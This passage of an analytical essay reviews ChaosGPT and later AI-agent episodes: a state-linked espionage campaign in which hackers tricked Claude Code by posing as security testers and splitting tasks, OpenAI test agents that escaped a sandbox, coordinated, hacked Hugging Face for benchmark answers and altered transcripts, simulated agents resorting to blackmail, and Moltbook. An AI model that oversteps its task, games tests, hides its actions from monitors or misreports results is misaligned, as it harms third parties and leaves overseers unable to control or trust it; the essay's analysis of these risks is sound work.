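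Bengio adds that giving access to a thousand times fewer people would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. This works when attempts are rare to begin with. If each user has a one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt, going from a million users to a thousand cuts the chance of at least one attempt from 63% to 0.1%. But going from a billion users to a million only cuts it from near certainty to 63%, so the risk would still be high if most attempts succeeded.

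### The unilateralist's curse

The Center for AI Safety called ChaosGPT an example of the "unilateralist's curse". The term comes from *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), where it has a narrower meaning.

In their account, several parties can each take some action alone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each judges independently, with some error, whether the action would help. If the action is harmful, most parties may see this, but the one that most overestimates its value can still go ahead. The more parties there are, the more likely it is that one of them makes a large enough mistake to act.

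One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home". The rabbits multiplied and became the country's most hated pests.

Bostrom and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which each party's estimate is the action's true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each party then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one does so is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 50% for four parties and 97% for twenty.

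The formula is the same as the one for malicious users, but *p* is here the chance of an honest mistake. Someone who wants to destroy humanity hasn't overestimated how much good that would do. The Center for AI Safety therefore stretched the term, but its point that one person acting alone can be enough doesn't depend on the name.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who care about the common good become less willing to act alone. They could share information, hold a vote, or ask themselves why everyone else has decided against acting. Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the group's bias towards acting. None of this would restrain a malicious user, who has no interest in the common good.

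The original idea fits other decisions better, such as whether to publicly release a powerful model or agent program. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a well-meaning research team that is excited to publish an AI with biological abilities, which other people could repurpose to develop weapons. If several teams have such a system and only one thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, that team can make the decision for everyone by publishing its system.

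The curse may apply to ChaosGPT's maker, whose motives are unknown. If the maker hoped to make the public more aware of the danger, creating ChaosGPT was a well-meant action that some others judged harmful.

### Was ill intent ever in doubt?

It was clear before ChaosGPT that some people want to kill others on a large scale. In 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, they wanted to bring about the end of the world. The attack is far better evidence of ill intent than an anonymous YouTube video that may have been a joke.

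The objection is largely right, but ChaosGPT did show how little effort it takes to tell an AI agent to destroy humanity. Its maker needed an OpenAI account, a free program and five sentences, whereas Aum Shinrikyo needed chemicals, people to release them and a plan for the attack. The example is also useful for answering people who find the idea of such an instruction absurd, and Bengio used it that way.

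Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people who don't want to kill anyone might also release a dangerous agent. Some people believe that AI should eventually replace humanity. The AI scientist Richard Sutton, for instance, has argued that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that "we should not resist". Others may grow attached to chatbots and demand that companies set them free. These people could release an agent without giving it a destructive goal.

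It is much harder to say how many people would actually do it. The share of sociopaths and psychopaths in the population, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention is around 3%, is a poor guide because almost none of them ever attempt mass murder. Views about the distant future of AI are also a poor guide, because a person can expect machines to succeed humanity without wanting to release a dangerous agent now.

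### Are the means the real obstacle?

Bengio writes that individuals generally can't act in ways that are catastrophic for humanity, but he worries that a capable AI would give people with terrible intentions the means to do so. Nuclear weapons require material and equipment that few people can get, while anyone can download software or pay for access to a model.

This is a good reason to treat software differently from bombs, but software alone cannot overcome every obstacle. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-discovery AI so that it rewarded toxicity. Within six hours, it generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. To turn a candidate into a weapon, somebody would still have to make the substance, check that it worked and find a way to spread it.

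Hendrycks and colleagues also cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They fear that AI assistants could make this number many times larger. An assistant could replace some of the training, but not necessarily the laboratory or the practical skill.

The obstacle is smallest when the target is another computer, because an agent that can find and exploit a security flaw needs few materials besides the software. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies offensive cyber operations as the main current concern about malicious use of agents. An agent might then use stolen money to obtain other things. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites North Korea, which has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. Bengio adds that an AI could pay criminals to do physical work, and they might not know who was paying them.

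So the lack of means is a very good answer to worries about ChaosGPT, an incompetent agent with almost no resources, but only a temporary answer to the general argument. How long it holds depends on how capable agents become and how well people protect the things an agent would need.

### Defenders have AI too

One reader of Bengio's first essay objected that a dangerous AI would face people with powerful AI systems of their own, not the humanity of 2023. If most users are well-meaning, most of the computing power and expertise might be on the defenders' side.

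The same reader suggested ways Bengio could still be right. It might be too difficult to build an AI that people can trust to defend them. Careful developers might agree to hold back while reckless ones carry on. Or attacking might be easier than defending, so an AI able to destroy the world could arrive before one able to protect it.

Whether attackers have the advantage depends on the kind of attack. In cryptography, a well-designed code can protect a message even from a very sophisticated opponent. Disease outbreaks are much harder to contain. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the US population within 100 days of its detection. Neither example shows whether attackers have the advantage with AI in general.

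In the FAQ, Bengio agrees that safe AI could help with defence by, for example, detecting new pathogens, stopping fraud and improving computer security, but he doesn't think this is enough. He is most concerned about a sudden improvement that puts one system far ahead of all the others, leaving defenders no time to catch up. He also notes that current computer defences are built for attacks with a single, carefully written program, and might not cope with a vast variety of attacks at once.

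OpenAI could easily have stopped ChaosGPT by blocking its maker's account, because the agent relied on the company's models. A LessWrong commenter saw this as an advantage of agents that need a company's API. If an agent uses a model that anyone can download and run, no company can stop it this way.

The fear that one attempt could be enough can also lead to drastic proposals. One LessWrong writer concluded in April 2023 that the world would need "very strong global monitoring, including breaking all encryption". A commenter replied that this would break the internet without solving the problem. Bengio also rejects total surveillance. He expects a government with such power to focus on keeping it, and he would rather limit access to superhuman systems that nobody has shown to be safe.

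### Misuse or misalignment?

Misuse is harm that a person directs an AI system to cause. *Regulating AI Agents* includes both running an agent for a malicious purpose and hijacking someone else's agent, for example by hiding instructions on a website it visits. ChaosGPT's maker ran the program and chose its goals, so this was misuse, or at least a staged version of it.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not intend. ChaosGPT's user told it to destroy humanity, and it tried to do so, though ineffectively. Even its attempt to deceive the helper agent served that goal.

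OpenAI had trained its models to decline harmful requests and presumably did not intend this one to comply, so in that sense the model's behaviour departed from its developer's intentions. But the failure was that the model accepted a bad goal from a person, not that it developed one itself.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) separates causes inside an AI system from causes outside it. It gives ChaosGPT as an example of an assistant that behaves in "a misaligned power-seeking way for exogenous reasons", meaning that the behaviour started with the user. The paper uses "misaligned" more broadly, but its explanation of where the goal came from is the same.

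A different AutoGPT run is a better example of misalignment. *AI Deception* (2023) describes how Dan Neidle, a British tax lawyer, asked the program to research advisers who were selling an improper tax avoidance scheme. It did so, then tried to alert the UK tax authority. Many people would approve of that step, but Neidle had not asked for it.

Researchers have since tested for more serious cases. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises simulations in which agents working for a company learned that it planned to replace them or change its strategy. Some acted against the company to defend their earlier goal, and some resorted to blackmail. Nobody had asked them to harm the company.

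Misuse and misalignment need different remedies. Making an AI follow its user's wishes more faithfully reduces the risk that it will do something the user didn't want, but also makes it more useful to someone who wants to cause harm. To prevent misuse, a developer also has to make the AI refuse some requests, check who gets access to it, or watch for signs of abuse. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend checking customers, limiting access to dangerous abilities, and holding developers legally liable for harm.

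Misuse can also lead to a loss of control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists intentional malicious use as a possible cause, alongside technical failures and cutting corners. ChaosGPT's fifth goal was to attain immortality by copying itself. If a capable agent succeeded at this, its maker could change their mind, press Ctrl+C and find copies still running elsewhere. The maker would have lost control of the agent even though it was following their original instruction.

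### Was it really seeking power?

In the second video, the model wrote that destroying humanity might take "more power and resources, which I currently do not have". This sounds like instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as gaining power and staying in operation. The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains that an agent can do more towards its goal if it continues to exist, and human control limits its power.

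ChaosGPT's remark is very weak evidence for instrumental convergence, because its maker had already asked for power in the prompt. The goal was also unusual. Almost anyone would expect destroying humanity to require a lot of power, but instrumental convergence is worrying because it is supposed to apply to harmless goals too.

Imitation explains the remark at least as well. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025), a paper about language models that play characters, includes an interview with a model playing a villain. The model answers that "the chaos and destruction that I cause is my purpose" and describes other people as "just pawns in my game". These answers sound very much like ChaosGPT, but the model was only answering questions, so a villain's role can evidently produce such language without any plan behind it.

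The two explanations are compatible, however. Human writing is full of people who realise they need money, allies or authority before they can get what they want. A model could learn this reasoning by imitation and then apply it to a new goal. If it acted on its conclusions competently, the effect on people would be much the same even if it had copied the idea from a novel.

An agent's actions are therefore better evidence than its statements about power. After deciding that it needed more power, ChaosGPT made no reported attempt to earn money or get into other computers. It did try to gain influence through a few tweets, but gaining influence was also one of its assigned goals.

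A fairer test would give an agent an ordinary job, such as organising a conference, with no villain's role and no mention of power in the prompt. Researchers would then check whether it tried to gain money or access the job did not require, and whether it did so across many jobs. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter mentioned a study that came closer to this, in which language models playing text-based games often sought power or acted deceptively. Games are also limited evidence, because a player who gathers power may only be following the story or trying to win.

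## What have more capable agents done since?

Researchers usually measure how much agents have improved since ChaosGPT by their time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR (2026), the testing group formerly called ARC Evals, estimates that the version of GPT-4 OpenAI released in March 2023 had a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes, meaning it would succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long.

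In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. That is about 270 times as long, or eight doublings in roughly three years. METR did not remeasure GPT-3.5, the model ChaosGPT probably used.

### What does a time horizon measure?

The test behind these figures has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid experienced professionals to do the work and averaged the times of those who succeeded. A model then attempts each task six times, inside a program that gives it tools and runs the agent loop. From the results, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, *p*. A simple curve of this type is:

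*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50% whatever *k* is. If *k* were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 4-hour tasks 80% of the time and 64-hour tasks 20% of the time.

A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can keep running, so running for four days, as ChaosGPT may have done, wouldn't have given it a four-day horizon. Success is also less random than "50%" suggests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

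The longest horizons are the least certain. Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, estimating the rest. It considers any result above 16 hours unreliable, so the Mythos figure mainly shows that the model was too capable for the test to measure reliably. In a separate note, METR (2026) adds that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months involve working with others.

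METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and included longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, although most of the human times are again estimates. Models did worse when a program couldn't check the answer. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

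Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of tasks agents can manage in real work, though he credits METR with working to improve its tests. He used OpenAI and Google figures on how their own staff use agents. As Faisal summarises them, agents at OpenAI could do 16-minute tasks 80% of the time, and those at Google could do 9-minute tasks at the same rate. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give horizons 41 and 33 times as long. These times can't be compared directly with the 16 hours for Mythos, because an 80% horizon is always shorter than a 50% one, but the gap is still very large.

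Nobody can place "destroy humanity" on METR's scale, because the scale relies on how long tasks take people and no such time exists for that goal. The scale does cover breaking into computers. A 50% success rate would be useless in accounting, but it can be enough for hacking, because a hacker who fails at most targets has still broken into the rest.

### Three later episodes

Three episodes resemble ChaosGPT in different ways. In 2025, hackers whom Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used agents for espionage. In 2026, agents on a social network called Moltbook posted threats against humanity. Later that year, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets.

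| | ChaosGPT | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the goal | An anonymous user | Hackers, probably working for a state | A test that OpenAI set | The agents' owners and the site's own instructions |
| Competence | Web searches and unpersuasive tweets | Successful break-ins | A successful break-in by a large group of agents | Fluent posts, but little conversation |
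| Access | Google, files and perhaps Twitter | Standard hacking tools and the internet | The internet, which OpenAI had meant to keep out of reach | Moltbook and whatever else an owner connected |
| Supervision | No approval of individual steps | Human approval of the main steps | Monitoring that failed to prevent the attack | Owners verified accounts, but didn't have to approve posts |
| Known damage | None | Stolen data | Access to credentials and some internal data | An exposed database, because of the site's poor security |

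### Espionage with people in charge

GTG-1002 is the misuse case closest to ChaosGPT, because people deliberately gave agents a harmful job. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

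Parts of the setup resembled AutoGPT. A program around the model kept track of the operation, divided it into small tasks and gave them to helper agents. The agents also wrote notes to files so the work could resume after an interruption. Unlike ChaosGPT's helper, which could only answer messages, these helpers could use tools. They looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, broke in and sorted the stolen data by how valuable it might be to a spy.

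People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, when to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the "tactical" work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. ChaosGPT's maker gave up approval of individual steps, which suited a video, but the hackers needed results and kept control of the steps that mattered most.

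The hackers also hid their purpose from Claude, whereas ChaosGPT's goals were written in its prompt. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they gave it small tasks that each looked innocent on its own.

Claude still made the kind of mistake that reviewers had seen in AutoGPT, which two and a half years earlier had reported success on a file upload that never happened. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained working passwords when they didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers therefore had to check what it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

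Several security experts doubted Anthropic's account. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt". Another expert, Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had not published any indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would help other organisations check whether the same attackers had targeted them. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can", and asked why the models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time.

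Tentler's question partly misreads the 80% to 90% figure, which is the AI's share of the work, not its success rate. Anthropic itself reported that the AI made up results and that there were far fewer confirmed break-ins than targets. Beaumont's complaint is harder to answer, because Anthropic is the only source for most of the story, and the story advertises the abilities of a product Anthropic sells.

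Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* also presents how autonomous the operation was as the main point in dispute. There is much the same uncertainty about ChaosGPT, because outsiders can't tell exactly how much its maker did. But the sceptics' doubts matter less for the question of misuse, because even if people did half the work instead of a tenth, they still used an agent to attack real organisations.

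Anthropic banned the accounts it identified over the next ten days and notified affected organisations. OpenAI could have cut off ChaosGPT in the same way. ChaosGPT's maker advertised the project on YouTube, though, while GTG-1002 had started its campaign before Anthropic noticed.

### A break-in that nobody ordered

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no instruction to harm anyone. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model it had not yet released on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can attack software through known security flaws. The company had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could see the models' full abilities. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the models escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's hidden answers.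 METR, which later helped investigate, thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work independently. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reported that about 1,200 of them found one another on a message board one agent had set up. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A lead agent assigned jobs to the others, and roughly 700 agents joined the attack.

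In their messages, the agents often acknowledged that hacking a real company was not part of the assignment. One decided to continue anyway, citing "task impossible, peers doing it". Investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that actually alerted it.

Some of this looks like a competent version of things ChaosGPT did badly or only wrote about:

- ChaosGPT's helper refused to take part, which made no difference to the run. When one of OpenAI's agents proposed contacting a real person through compromised access, another vetoed the idea and the first agent dropped it.
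- ChaosGPT's model wrote that it should conceal its intentions, while its maker published them. OpenAI's agents actually hid some of what they were doing, and altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined.
- ChaosGPT had an impossible goal and moved on to an easier one, which led to a few more tweets. OpenAI's agents responded to a task they considered impossible by attacking a third party.

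Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. It found no evidence of changes to its public models or software, but was still checking at the time whether the attack had affected customers' data.

People disagreed about what to call this. Headline writers said the AI had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that it had not run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He thought it had simply cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. He said that breaking into someone else's systems was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods.

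Neither claimed that the models had developed malicious goals. They disagree about whether an instruction to pass a test covers whatever an agent does to pass it. The goal came from OpenAI, as Woodward says, but the agents described the attack in their own messages as outside the scope of the task, so it is hard to say they were simply doing what OpenAI asked. Under the definition used for ChaosGPT, this was a modest kind of misalignment, because the agents pursued their assigned task by means OpenAI had not intended.

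It is also only partly an example of a harmless goal leading to harm, because the agent broke into a company during a hacking test with weakened safeguards. A break-in by an agent organising a conference would be much more surprising.

The experts mostly blamed the supervision. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the test did not appear to be well isolated or well monitored. After the incident, OpenAI said it had added monitoring that evaluates an agent's full sequence of actions, and Casper was surprised it hadn't done so before. AutoGPT's default setting had the same weakness because it asked the user to approve one command at a time. Each step of a harmful plan can look reasonable on its own.

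Reconstructing the incident was difficult too. An outside team from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had six days and covered only a small part of what happened. There was so much data that the researchers relied on AI agents to read it, and those agents sometimes missed evidence or confidently got things wrong. ChaosGPT is hard for outsiders to reconstruct for the opposite reason, because its maker published only two videos.

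OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so the behaviour was not a one-off. The company reported 0% for its newer model, Astra. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so the result is weak evidence about other ways an agent might exceed its instructions.

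### Moltbook and the return of the cartoon villain

The nearest equivalent to ChaosGPT as a public spectacle is Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program by the software engineer Peter Steinberger. Like AutoGPT, OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and connects a language model to tools. The main difference is that OpenClaw keeps running in the background and can act on a schedule.

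*Form Without Function* (2026) explains how the agents came to post. An owner installs a set of instructions for using Moltbook and verifies the agent by email and with a post on X, formerly Twitter. The agent then fetches a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows it step by step. It checks the latest posts, may comment on one or write its own, and then returns to its other tasks.

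Some of the results resembled ChaosGPT's posts. Newstex's *The agents are real but the hype is not* describes one bot that was "just waiting for permission to end everything" and boasted of knowing 50,000 ways to end civilisation. Other agents wrote poetry, debated whether they were conscious or founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", referring to a point at which humans lose control of AI progress.

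Much of this was less independent than it looked. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) summarises several investigations. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that the site's database was unsecured. The news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent they liked. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots were linked to marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

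Stewart also told Fortune (2026) about a middle category, in which an AI writes the text but a person guides the topic with a prompt. ChaosGPT's tweets belong in it too, if the model wrote them.

Li tried to measure the human share from the timing of posts. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it will make the intervals less regular. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced.

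Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Posts calling for an end to humanity first appeared on 30 January, from an account in the unclear middle group. They fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after a 44-hour shutdown that required owners to reconnect their agents by hand. None of the six popular themes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

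These percentages are rough and probably undercount autonomous agents. An agent can check the site on schedule but post only some of the time, which makes the gaps between its posts irregular without human involvement. If it posts after each check with probability *q*, its score over a long period will be about √(1 − *q*). An agent that posts after one check in four would score 0.87 and fall in the middle group. An agent could even score above 1 just because its owner switches the laptop off at night.

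Li is also inconsistent about the shutdown, writing in one place that the irregular accounts returned first because people were operating them, and in another that the regular accounts returned first because they needed no people. The evidence that anyone could post as any agent, and that some screenshots were fake, is stronger than the timing analysis.

*On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's description of the site as "more puppetry than autonomy". Cobus Greyling, who works for a company that builds agent systems, went further in the same article and said that nothing happens there "without explicit human direction". Setting up an agent does take human direction, but the agents can then check the site and post without asking anyone, so his claim is too strong for individual posts. ChaosGPT similarly chose its own searches after its maker had given it a character.

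The agents were also poor at interacting with each other. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, built a working hierarchy within one test. Their shared task may explain some of this difference, but the models and tools also differed, so the comparison can't show whether it does.

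### Which judgements from 2023 held up?

AutoGPT's developers probably came closest to predicting what later agents did. They warned that in continuous mode the program, whatever its goal, might "carry out actions you would not usually authorise", which fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Most of the attention in April 2023 went to ChaosGPT's wicked goals, but the warning about ordinary use has proved more accurate than the alarmed articles.

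Agents have since gained some of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues found missing in ChaosGPT. They have hacked real organisations and kept up long operations, though people approved the main steps in GTG-1002's case. Neither episode involved an agent that copied itself to other computers and kept running after its operators tried to stop it.

Yoshua Bengio asked what would happen in "5 or 10 years". For hacking, the answer was clear in less than three. The LessWrong commenter who found AutoGPT's failure reassuring acknowledged that AI might become much better at planning within about five years. That estimate now looks cautious, at least for tasks whose results a computer can check. The forum user who asked about later models' hacking skills was right to worry about them, although ChaosGPT's search for a bomb was no evidence of such skills.

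The Center for AI Safety's argument that one malicious person could be enough remains untested. GTG-1002 was a well-funded professional group that wanted information rather than destruction. Anthropic thinks less experienced groups could now attempt attacks of this size, but the case it reported didn't involve such a group. Nothing agents have done in these episodes comes close to causing human extinction, which would take much more than access to other people's computers.

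thezvi had hoped that building weak agents early would give people a chance to correct their mistakes while the problems were small. There was some correction after the Hugging Face break-in. Axios reported that OpenAI had slowed its development of new models to strengthen its safeguards, and that more than 100 companies had signed a letter warning of "far more widespread and sophisticated" attacks.
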